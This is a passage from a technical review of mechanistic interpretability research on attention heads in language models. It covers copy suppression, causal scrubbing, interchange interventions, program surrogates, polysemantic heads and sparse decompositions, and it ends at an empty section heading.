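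To measure their share, the researchers recorded each later component's direct contribution to the logit difference before the removal ($x_c$) and after it ($y_c$). The share of component $c$ is

$$\frac{y_c-x_c}{\sum_i (y_i-x_i)}$$

where the sum covers all the components after the Name Mover Heads. The shares of 10.7 and 11.10 add up to 39%. This applies to one task in one model after the removal of three particular heads, and gives no estimate of how much self-repair is due to copy suppression in general.

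Another experiment supports the proposed cause. The researchers replaced only the input that the negative heads receive from the Name Mover Heads, using values from sentences with three different names. Both heads then attended about equally to the two names in the sentence, with a difference of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

The Backup Name Mover Heads, by contrast, attend *less* to a name when the Name Mover Heads predict it, and they raise the logits of the names they attend to. For most of them, removing the name's unembedding direction from their queries made little difference, so the signal that controls them is also unidentified.

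The two negative heads also compensate for each other. Once 10.7 has suppressed a word, the model predicts it less strongly, so 11.10 suppresses it less. When the researchers cut all of 10.7's indirect paths, the earlier suppression no longer affected 11.10's input, and 11.10 presumably suppressed the same words again. Leaving the path between the two heads intact halved the increase in loss, from 0.0016 to 0.0008. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, found the same connection without running any text through the model. They measured how much the directions one head writes overlap with those another reads. The overlap between 10.7's output and 11.10's queries was among the twenty largest output-to-query overlaps in GPT-2 small.

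### Why a model would learn this

The study does not settle why training produces such a head. One hypothesis, which Wang and colleagues had also suggested, is that the head prevents overconfidence. Its direct effect makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, whereas most other heads make the model more so, but this could be a side effect. Another hypothesis is that earlier components learn to copy words crudely and the head learns to correct them. A third is that the head cancels a tendency to repeat the current token, which arises when embedding and unembedding share a matrix. This cannot be the general explanation, because copy suppression also occurs in Pythia models, which have separate matrices.

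Later evidence fits the second hypothesis. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows a suppressing head through the training of Pythia-160M on indirect-object sentences. At step 2,000, the head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name and had almost no effect on that name's logit. By step 3,000, it gave that mention 85% of its attention, and its suppression of the name continued to grow until the end of training. Copying appeared before suppression, but this order does not prove that copying caused the head to form.

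### Other heads and later studies

The rule also covers behaviour that researchers had described separately. Some heads lower the logit of the token an induction head would predict, so after "Barack Obama … Barack" they make "Obama" less likely. Across several families of models, the heads that do this on random repeated tokens also tend to suppress the correct name in indirect-object sentences. Head 10.7 scored highest on both. A researcher who studied only one of these tasks might have concluded that the head was specialised for it.

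*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) makes a similar point about prompts that contain a false statement. An earlier study proposed that certain heads help the model answer truthfully by suppressing the false answer. The 2025 paper suggests that head 10.7 suppresses copying more generally, in which case it would also suppress a true answer that appeared in the prompt.

The description has been harder to extend to larger models. Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters also have copy-suppressing heads, but their effects are much weaker. On the indirect-object task, there is no clear division in those models between heads that promote the right name and heads that suppress it. McDougall and colleagues found no other head that fitted the rule as cleanly as 10.7.

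No later study appears to have described a language-model head more completely over such a wide range of text. Kissane and colleagues surveyed all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with sparse autoencoders and again found suppression in layer 10, mainly from head 10.7. But they examined only ten features per head and call the method a rough heuristic. Hayes, Li and Andreas wrote programs for far more heads in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), but these programs reproduce only where the heads attend. The researchers also state that no model's attention heads are fully characterised.

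Head 10.7 may also have been an unusually easy case. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorts attention into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token. For the median head, the best-fitting operation covers less than a quarter of the attention, even after excluding positions where heads put attention they aren't using. This figure measures attention rather than effect on the output, so it isn't directly comparable with 76.9%, but it suggests that few heads would fit a single rule as well as 10.7 does.

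## Testing a described role by putting it in the head's place

Researchers can score a circuit's faithfulness, completeness and minimality without saying what any head in it does. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, point out that ablations in general are better at showing which components matter than what information each one processes.

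To test a description, the researcher works out what it implies about some value inside the network, replaces the real value accordingly, and runs the rest of the model. If the description is correct, the model's behaviour should stay the same when the replacement preserves everything that matters according to the description, and change in the predicted way when it does not.

### Interchange interventions

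Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates one version with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose a researcher thinks that the network adds the first two numbers to get a subtotal $S$ and then adds the third, and that a group of neurons called L3 holds $S$. The test has four steps:

1. Run the algorithm on [1, 3, 5]. The subtotal is 4 and the output is 9.
2. Run it on [4, 5, 6]. The subtotal is 9 and the output is 15.
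3. Run it on [1, 3, 5] again, but set the subtotal to 9. The output is now 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Run the network on [1, 3, 5], but overwrite L3 with its value from [4, 5, 6].

If the network outputs 14, the hypothesis passes. If L3 held only the first number, the output would be 4 + 3 + 5 = 12, and if it held the sum of the first and third numbers, the output would be 10 + 3 = 13.

This is activation patching with an exact prediction attached. Researchers call it an interchange intervention, and the theory behind it is causal abstraction. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if the two give the same outputs under all the corresponding interventions. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines as the proportion of interventions on which they agree. For a set $P$ of input pairs, with a base input $b$ and a source input $s$,

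$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{network}(b;\,L3\leftarrow s)=\text{algorithm}(b;\,S\leftarrow s)\big]$$

If the base and source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy. When the inputs differ, IIA is a stricter test, and a network that adds perfectly can still fail it.

The researcher also has to find the right location. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) notes that any location could in principle be the right one, but testing them all would be intractable. The subtotal may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often learn an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that expresses the hidden vector in new coordinates. They swap one of these coordinates and convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a suitable $\phi$, traditionally a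 rotation.

### Why a high interchange score can mislead

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls a matching output "a piece of evidence" for a hypothesis. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how an unused location would score. If a variable has two equally common values, half of all random input pairs share a value, and swapping the variable between them should not change the output. A network that solves the task would therefore score about 50% even at a location it never uses.

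The alignment map $\phi$ is a more serious problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different hidden vectors, so a complicated enough map can tell the inputs apart and carry out the algorithm itself. In their experiments, such maps reached 100% IIA on the indirect-object task in untrained language models with random weights.

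The maps needed for a perfect score became simpler as the models trained, so a map's complexity carries some information about the network. But the researchers know of no principled way to trade complexity against accuracy.

Restricting the map to linear functions does not fully solve this. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can combine two unrelated directions in a model so that they look like one feature. Suppose one coordinate is −3 for a masculine subject and +3 for a feminine one, and nothing later in the model uses it. A second coordinate is positive for a singular subject and negative for a plural one, and it determines the verb. "The man next to the counter" then gives (−3, 1), "The woman next to the counter" gives (3, 1), and the model continues both with "is".

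Now test the absurd hypothesis that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". A 45° rotation produces the coordinate

$$u=\frac{\text{gender}-\text{number}}{\sqrt2}$$

Copying $u$ from the woman's sentence into the man's changes (−3, 1) to (0, −2). The number coordinate is now negative, so the model predicts "are". This matches the hypothesis, even though the model never uses gender to choose a verb.

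The researchers found a feature of this kind in Pythia-1B using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They then tested a more plausible hypothesis from *MIB*, that a model adding two-digit numbers stores whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not reliably produce this change in Llama-3.1-8B, but the more flexible map could.

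When Sutter and colleagues deleted the two dimensions that this map found, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. They acknowledge that self-repair might hide part of a real contribution. But they could use the same carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which suggests that the map created the connection between the signal and the answer.

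Even a genuine match may hold for only some inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) looks for subsets of inputs within which every swap gives the predicted result, since a single average hides them. An IIA of 80% could mean that one swap in five fails on all kinds of input, or that the description is perfect for 89% of inputs and fails whenever a swap involves any of the others. Each swap uses two inputs, and 0.89² is about 0.8. More than one algorithm may also get a perfect score on the same network, as Méloux and colleagues found with very small networks.

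### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) introduces a method that simultaneously changes everything that should not matter under the hypothesis being tested, whereas an interchange intervention usually changes something that should matter.

The standard example is a network that receives three numbers and answers yes or no. Under the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, and D answers yes if either check succeeds. The third number and component C are irrelevant. Starting from the input (5, 6, 7), for which the answer is yes, the procedure works backwards from the output:

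1. Only D's answer should matter to the output, so pick another input for which it is also yes, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. On (8, 0, 4), A's check succeeds and B's fails. Take A's activation from any input whose first number is above 3, and B's from any input whose second number is 3 or less.
3. Only the first number should matter to A, so take the other two numbers that A receives from another random input. Do the same for B with its irrelevant numbers.
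4. Take C's activation from a random input.

The network now runs on a mixture of several inputs. If the hypothesis is correct, it should still answer yes. Repeating this many times gives an average loss, which the researchers compare with the intact model's loss and with the loss after shuffling the correct answers:

$$\text{performance recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{model}}}$$

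Redwood Research applied this to a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. They thought two heads checked that the sequence began with an open parenthesis and had equal numbers of each kind, while a third head checked that no parenthesis closed before it had opened. This outline recovered 88% of the performance when they added a detailed account of the two heads' inputs, 84% when they added one for the third head instead, and 72% when they added both. The score fell because each extra claim allows more replacements, which give the hypothesis more ways to fail.

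They also tested the textbook description of induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. In that description, a first-layer head marks each token with the one before it. A second-layer head then finds a token whose predecessor matches the current token and copies it. On web text where this strategy often helps, the description recovered only 35% of the performance.

This rose to 86% after the researchers revised the hypothesis to let the induction head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, let more of the first layer's output reach it, and treat three first-layer heads that attend to repeated tokens as a special case. The revised hypothesis is a better description, but part of the gain came from claiming less. Each additional path that may carry information rules out some replacements, and a hypothesis under which everything matters would pass perfectly.

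A wrong description can also score well. Causal scrubbing tests only which inputs a component treats alike, so a component that signals "greater than 3" and one that signals "3 or less" would pass equally well. If two features always occur together in the dataset, the method cannot show which one a component detects. It cannot test a replacement if the dataset contains no suitable input, and it works poorly for continuous quantities because it requires exact matches.

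An incomplete description may score better than it should. Suppose a researcher describes the heads that copy a word but omits the heads that suppress copying. Scrubbing then replaces the suppressing heads' outputs with random ones. On texts where copying gives the right answer, this can improve the predictions and offset faults elsewhere in the description.

A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, admitted that he no longer knew how to interpret the percentages. In a later review, he still considered the measure the most reasonable one available, but doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy. According to a reply to the review, explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic held up quite well under the same kind of test.

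### Python programs as surrogates for attention

Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing both take their replacement values from the network. A surrogate calculates them independently, so it has to specify the values as well as which inputs are equivalent. Hayes and colleagues tried surrogates for every head in GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B, Llama-3B and BERT-base.

The researchers first recorded each head's attention weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They then gave a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, a summary of the strongest 2.5% of the weights and asked for a Python function that takes a sentence and returns the full table of attention weights. The function could use standard tools for parsing English. After scoring it, they showed the language model the function's best and worst predictions and asked for one revision. The process cost about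 $150 and produced 1,664 functions, one per head.

The score was intersection over union (IoU), which compares the true weights $A$ with the predicted weights $\hat A$:

$$\text{IoU}(A,\hat A)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}$$

Suppose a head gives three positions weights of 0.27, 0.72 and 0.01, and a program predicts 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02. The smaller values at each position sum to 0.75 and the larger ones to 1.25, so the score, which is the ratio of the two sums, is 0.60. Since attention from each position sums to one, a program that places a share $m$ of the attention correctly (0.75 in this example) scores $m/(2-m)$.

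For each head, the researchers then searched the whole library for the best-fitting program. The last column below shows each mean score converted with this formula.

| Model | Heads | Mean score of the best program | Attention placed correctly at that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 69% | 82% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 74% | 85% |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 79% | 88% |

The fit was much worse for BERT, whose heads can attend to later words as well as earlier ones. The same paper reports lower means in a separate comparison, 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama, and does not explain the difference.

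For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads (138 of 144) and 99.9% of TinyLlama's, the best program was one written for a different head. The programs written for the heads themselves averaged only 46% in GPT-2 and 28% in TinyLlama. The language model was therefore not very good at working out a head's rule from examples of its attention. It produced a large collection of common patterns, and the search matched heads to them. A program found this way can still be accurate, but it is more likely to describe a type of head than the peculiarities of one.

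### Running the model with programs in it

Hayes and colleagues next replaced heads' attention weights with the programs' predictions while the model ran, starting with the highest-scoring heads. They measured perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on TinyStories. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average across the three models, equivalent to a loss increase of about 0.15.

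Programs of the wrong type did far more damage. When the researchers gave each head a random program from another category, such as a grammatical pattern for a head that attends to the first token, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads. The programs therefore capture something that matters to the models. (The categories overlapped more than the researchers had intended, so this is not a perfectly clean comparison.)

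Setting the same heads' outputs to zero is a harder baseline to beat. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs always did less damage than zeroing them. In TinyLlama, the two methods showed no visible difference until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or zeroed.

The researchers also tested the models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday reasoning. Replacing up to 30–40% of the heads with programs did not significantly reduce accuracy, and they conclude that programs can almost completely capture the function of that many heads. But deleting the heads gave nearly the same results until about half of them were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama, so accuracy over that range is little evidence that the programs are right. Each set also had only 200 questions, which gives an accuracy near 50% a standard error of about 3.5 percentage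 points, so small losses would be hard to detect.

The likely reason is that many of the easiest heads attend mostly to the first token. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head that is not useful on a given text often puts most of its attention on that token, a pattern called an attention sink. A short program can reproduce this pattern almost exactly, and removing the head does little harm. This also complicates the finding that higher-scoring programs cause smaller increases in perplexity, since the heads with the highest scores may be the ones that matter least.

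IoU can miss what such a head does when it is active. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token and 10% to a name it copies. A program that attends only to the first token scores 0.9/1.1, or 82%, but leaves out the copying, which is the only useful thing the head does. Hayes and colleagues warn that many of the heads in this group occasionally do something else. They attribute the higher scores of larger models to specialisation, but a larger share of attention sinks could produce the same trend.

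A program also replaces only the head's attention pattern, while the real OV circuit still determines what the head writes. The copy-suppression ablation instead kept head 10.7's own attention and restricted its output. A replacement for the whole head would have to supply both the attention pattern and the output.

When many heads are replaced at once, replacing the later ones could hide some of the damage from replacing the earlier ones. Real heads read the residual stream, but the programs read the original text. If a poor program early in the model damages the residual stream, a later real head may attend to the wrong place, but the damage won't change where a program in its position attends.

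The experiment still measures the error for every head, which few descriptions of heads do. Much remains unexplained, since many heads scored below 60%, meaning that even the best program put more than a quarter of their attention in the wrong place.

### Swapping the weights of two heads

If two heads do the same thing, each should work in the other's place. Haklay and colleagues used this idea to test the groups researchers sort heads into, such as the Name Mover Heads. For each pair of heads in a circuit, they exchanged the QK weights and, in a separate run, the OV weights. They measured how much each exchange changed the model's next-token probabilities on 40 examples of the task.

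The measure was based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. With $P$ for the original probabilities, $Q$ for the probabilities after the swap, and $M$ for the average of the two,

$$\text{JSD}=\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

The distance between two heads is the average effect of the two exchanges:

$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{QK}}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

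They then scored each grouping with the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well clusters are separated. For a head whose average distance is $a$ to the rest of its own group and $b$ to the nearest other group,

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The score is close to 1 if the head is much more interchangeable with its own group than with any other, and negative if some other group is a better match. The mean scores were:

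| Task and model | Researchers' groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.21 | −0.28 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 small | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Coloured objects, GPT-2 Medium | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| Entity tracking, LLaMA-7B | 0.17 | −0.24 |

Random groups score below zero because $b$ is the distance to the *nearest* other group, and in a random grouping one of the other groups will often be closer to a head than its own group is, by chance. The researchers' groups scored higher than random ones on every task, so they reflect real similarities between heads. For example, Name Mover Head 10.0 was closer to the other Name Mover Heads than to heads from other groups.

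However, the separation is modest. A score of 0.21 means roughly that a head's distance to its own group is 79% of its distance to the nearest other group. For the coloured-objects circuit, the figure is 98%, so its heads are barely more interchangeable within groups than between them.

A low score does not necessarily mean that a grouping is wrong. Two heads in different layers might do the same job but read and write different directions in the residual stream, so swapping their weights would break both. Averaging the two exchanges can also make different heads look more similar than they are. A Name Mover Head and a Negative Name Mover Head might attend to similar places but write opposite things, and their similar QK circuits would then raise their score. Two heads that hardly affect the task will also look alike, because swapping them changes little.

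The test also does not show what a group does. The entity-tracking groups have the second-highest score, even though the published description of that circuit's "value fetcher" heads does not fit most of those heads individually.

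## Heads that do several things, and smaller units of description

Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, has a head in an early layer that helps the model track the width of a line of text. The head attends from each newline to an earlier one. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined the same head on a broad sample of text and found two more behaviours. The model's tokenizer splits the years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second token to the first. The head also attends between the parts of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

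A researcher who tested this head only on line breaks could repeatedly confirm the line-width description, but it would still be false as a description of the head. Researchers call such a head polysemantic, meaning it does several unrelated things. Descriptions of single heads can also fail when several heads share a job that none does alone. Both problems have led researchers to look for smaller units to describe.

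A polysemantic head need not cause errors later in the network. Its output is a vector with many dimensions, so it can write each behaviour's result in a different direction, and later components can read one result without the others. A single MLP neuron can't separate results this way because it always writes in the same direction.

Separating a head's behaviours doesn't fully describe them. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither its attention patterns on ordinary text nor a close analysis of individual examples had revealed that limit.

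### Singular directions of head 9.6

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked for separate functions inside head 9.6 of GPT-2 small, one of the Name Mover Heads. They used singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple terms:

$$W=\sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top$$

In an OV circuit, each term reads one direction and writes another, with strength $\sigma_k$. In a QK circuit, each term matches a direction at the destination with one at the source. Across terms, the directions on each side are orthogonal to one another. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 such terms in its QK circuit and 65 in its OV circuit, counting the constants.

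The researchers gave every term in the model a weight $m_k$ between 0 and 1. They then trained these weights to keep the model's predictions $P$ unchanged while making the weights as small as possible:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_m)+\lambda\sum_k m_k$$

In head 9.6, three of the directions with high weights have readable patterns. Direction 1 responds very strongly to the first token of the text and hardly at all to the others. Direction 7 separates names, which average +3.52, from actions such as "went" and "gave", which average −4.44. Direction 28 also responds to names, often more strongly at their first mention. In one sentence, "Kevin" scored 5.22 the first time and 2.07 the second.

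These different signals may not reflect different jobs. Detecting names and telling first mentions from repeats would clearly help a head copy names. The response to the first token might only be an attention sink, especially since Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in other heads. The line-width head is much clearer evidence that one head can do unrelated things.

A small set of directions can replace whole heads, but some of the model's behavior is lost. On the indirect-object task, the researchers kept about 9% of the directions. The model's accuracy fell from 79% to 70%, and its predictions matched the original's 77% of the time. On a task about completing a year with a later one, they kept about 5% of the directions, and only 33% of the predictions matched.

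Even 9% is a lot of units. If the same share applied to the attention heads alone, it would be about 1,600 directions, compared with 26 heads in the original circuit. Ahmad and colleagues also assume that the model's functions lie along directions at right angles. They acknowledge that this assumption has no formal justification and that they have not established what each direction causes.

### A survey of all 144 heads

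Kissane and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to estimate how common polysemantic heads are in GPT-2 small. They trained one autoencoder per layer on the outputs of its twelve heads, joined into a single vector of 768 numbers. Each feature the autoencoder learned is a direction $d_i$ in that space, so it splits into twelve slices of 64 numbers, one for each head. The share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is

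$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

For every head, the researchers took the ten features with the largest shares and read examples of text that activated them. The ten features were all closely related in only 14 heads. The researchers concluded that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. Their ablations of head 10.2, which matters for two unrelated tasks, support this conclusion without relying on autoencoders.

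The 90% estimate could be too low, because a head whose top ten features match may have an unrelated eleventh. It could also be too high, because one general rule can produce features that look unrelated. The autoencoders found hundreds of induction features, each of which predicts one particular token, and a single induction head could write many of them.

It can be hard to judge whether a head does one thing or several. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had found to select answers to multiple-choice questions. On other text, it copies the label in a sentiment task or helps continue a dialogue between two speakers. Different features are active in each case, but the head always seems to copy whatever the model has marked as relevant. The researchers' best guess is that this is one behaviour, though they are not fully convinced. The share of heads that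 count as polysemantic therefore depends partly on how abstract a description one accepts.

Attention features can also correct descriptions that are too broad. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 both count as induction heads, but the top features of 5.1 involved matches of at least two tokens. Kissane and colleagues tested this on real text by replacing one token so that only a single token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the token predicted by induction fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's was still 0.43.

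To measure what the features miss, Kissane and colleagues replaced a layer's attention output with the autoencoder's reconstruction and compared the increase in the model's loss with the increase from deleting that output. The reconstructions recovered between 76% and 99% of the loss, depending on the layer. Even a perfect description of every feature in the worst layer would leave unexplained 24% of the loss reduction that the layer's attention output provides. About 80% of the features they sampled were interpretable. The features describe what the heads write, and the researchers left the QK circuits unexplained.

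### Heads that nearly follow one rule

Head 1.5 of GPT-2 small attends from a word to other words in the same category. "Red" attends to "blue" and "green", and "cat" attends to "dog", but a word doesn't usually attend to itself or to variants such as "RED". If the text contains no other word from the category, the head attends to the start-of-text token. Removing information about position, or the output of the previous attention layer, hardly changes this pattern.

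The weights show how a head can prefer similar words to identical ones. The symmetric part of its QK matrix has eigenvectors $p_k$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, and gives two tokens $x$ and $y$ the score

$$\sum_k \lambda_k\,(p_k\cdot x)(p_k\cdot y)$$

Suppose there are only two eigenvectors, one for the category with eigenvalue +1 and one for the individual word with eigenvalue −1. Let "red" be (2, 1), "blue" (2, −1) and an unrelated word (0, 1). "Red" then scores 4 + 1 = 5 with "blue", 4 − 1 = 3 with itself and −1 with the unrelated word. In the real head, 33 of 64 eigenvalues are negative. Scaling them up strengthens the avoidance of identical words, and scaling them down weakens it.

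This rule is still only approximate. The score varies continuously with the similarity of two tokens, peaking at about 0.95, so it has no sharp category boundary. The main test used a shuffled list of words from hand-picked categories, which provides little evidence about ordinary sentences. The rule also doesn't describe what the head writes.

A head in a middle layer of Claude Haiku 3.5 shows how such a rule can break down on ordinary text. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each said five named cities were in one country, although one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other. The weights seemed to confirm the rule, since a country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities.

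But many texts from the wider sample did not fit the rule. In one, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to "a" in "a real laugh". The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The rule still worked in a sense, but it applied to the copied information, which was not visible in the words. Other examples had nothing to do with places, and the researchers regard the rule as only part of what the head does.

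### Attribution graphs and attention patterns

An attribution graph traces how a model reached its answer to one prompt. Its nodes are sparse features, and its edges show how much each feature contributed to later ones. In the version Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, the features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce what the MLPs compute. To make the contributions add up, the method keeps every attention pattern fixed at its value on that prompt. The graph can therefore show what information a head moved, but not why the head attended where it did.

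Researchers have since extended the method to attention scores. If the residual streams at the destination and source are sums of features $f_m$ and $g_n$ with strengths $a_m$ and $b_n$, then the score before scaling and softmax is a sum over pairs:

$$\sum_{m,n} a_m b_n\,(W_Q f_m)\cdot(W_K g_n)$$

Luger and colleagues used this to explain a head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" in a poem. The largest term pairs a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with one for a newline after an "ee" sound. The head's OV circuit then copies the newline. The head is doing a looser form of induction that matches sounds instead of exact tokens.

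Such an explanation covers one pair of positions in one text. With 100 active features at each position, the sum has 10,000 terms for every head and every pair of positions. The explanation also leaves out the softmax. Luger and colleagues have so far examined attention between individual pairs of positions, so they would miss a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B", which depends on competition among positions.

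Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, add two criticisms. The average connections between features are noisy, so researchers have to build a new graph for each prompt. Explanations of attention scores also tend to involve many heads, which Gao and colleagues attribute to behaviours that overlap across heads.

The transcoder may also reproduce a model's results by a different method. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, which reach the same result in different ways. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a small logical network whose workings were known. The transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same results.

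### One job spread over several heads

Two heads could do a job together that is invisible when each is studied alone. Suppose one head raises the logit of a word by 1 in both legal and medical texts, and a second raises it by 1 in legal texts but lowers it by 1 in medical ones. Together they raise it by 2 in legal texts and leave it unchanged in medical ones, even though each head alone changes it in both.

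Researchers have built toy models that behave in related ways, but as of May 2026 Luger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case in a real large language model of heads sharing a job that makes sense only when the heads are considered together. They would not count heads that cooperate but make sense individually, like the Name Mover Heads. The best evidence for shared jobs comes from a much smaller language model and from a method that does not treat heads as separate units.

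### Parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split a model's weights instead of its activations. Like singular value decomposition, their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

But there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, and they need not be at right angles to each other. An extra term holds whatever the pieces miss, so the total equals the original weights. Training favours pieces that are rarely needed. For each text, a learned function estimates which pieces matter, and an adversary removes the others, wholly or partly, in the combination that does the most damage. Training penalises any harm to the output, so a piece can count as irrelevant only if the model works without it even in a bad case.

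The researchers applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Out of 38,912 possible pieces, about 10,000 remained in use, and the model needed about 205 of them at a typical position. The attention pieces usually spanned several heads. For example, one query piece in layer 1 responds to some forms of the verb "to be". Combined with a particular key piece, the query piece detects the word "it" followed by one of those forms.

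Bushnaq and colleagues believe this may be the first satisfying decomposition of attention computations that involve several heads. As a proof of concept, they also edited the weights by hand and changed how the model predicts emotions. The pieces overlap somewhat, since a second key piece does mostly the same job in detecting "it is".

The method has not yet worked as well in larger models. Cao and colleagues compared it with their own method on one MLP matrix of Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. They gave a language model five texts, four that activated one piece and one that activated a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 62% of the time for pieces found by their method and 20% of the time, no better than guessing, for pieces found by the method of Bushnaq and colleagues.

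Cao and colleagues tie each piece to a feature in the model's activations and train it to reproduce the output of its own matrix, instead of relying on changes in the model's final answer. The method works in models with up to eight billion parameters, but this comparison covered only one matrix in each of three models. Cao and colleagues also dropped the training against harmful removals, which had given mixed or negative results. Their pieces are therefore easier to interpret but lack the safeguard the other method uses to keep its pieces faithful to the model.

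### Models trained with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues instead trained models that should be easier to analyze. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could therefore connect to only a few others.

The models learned to continue Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it, replacing everything else with averages. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

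One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The first MLP layer produces two signals at the opening mark, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for whether it is single or double. An attention head in layer 10 uses the presence signal as its key and the type signal as its value, so it attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The two signals account for both where the head attends and what it writes, at least for this task.

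Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. A head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head tests whether the average is high enough. If two open brackets each contribute 1, the average is 0.2 after ten tokens but 0.05 after 40. The explanation predicts that the model will fail on long nested lists. The model did fail on them, even when all of it was running and not just the circuit, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. These failures are much stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size.

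Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Sparser weights make the circuits easier to interpret but the model less capable, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Some nodes also remain polysemantic, particularly in circuits for more complex tasks.

A small circuit may not be the one the model uses. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) reproduces most of the size advantage but finds serious faults in the pruning. Pruning also produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one.

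In another test, a head in the pruned circuit spread its attention evenly over the text, while the corresponding head in the full model attended strongly to a name. Some nodes responded to different things after pruning. On a new type of sentence that required choosing between "him" and "her", many of the circuits were nearly always wrong, while the full model was right 81% of the time.

These results are evidence against the pruning method, but not necessarily against sparse training. The experiments also set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to average values, which may give more faithful circuits. One reply to the post suggested letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to remove, as in parameter decomposition. A circuit that works only when a particular combination of nodes is removed would then fail.

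### Do smaller units make full accounts possible?

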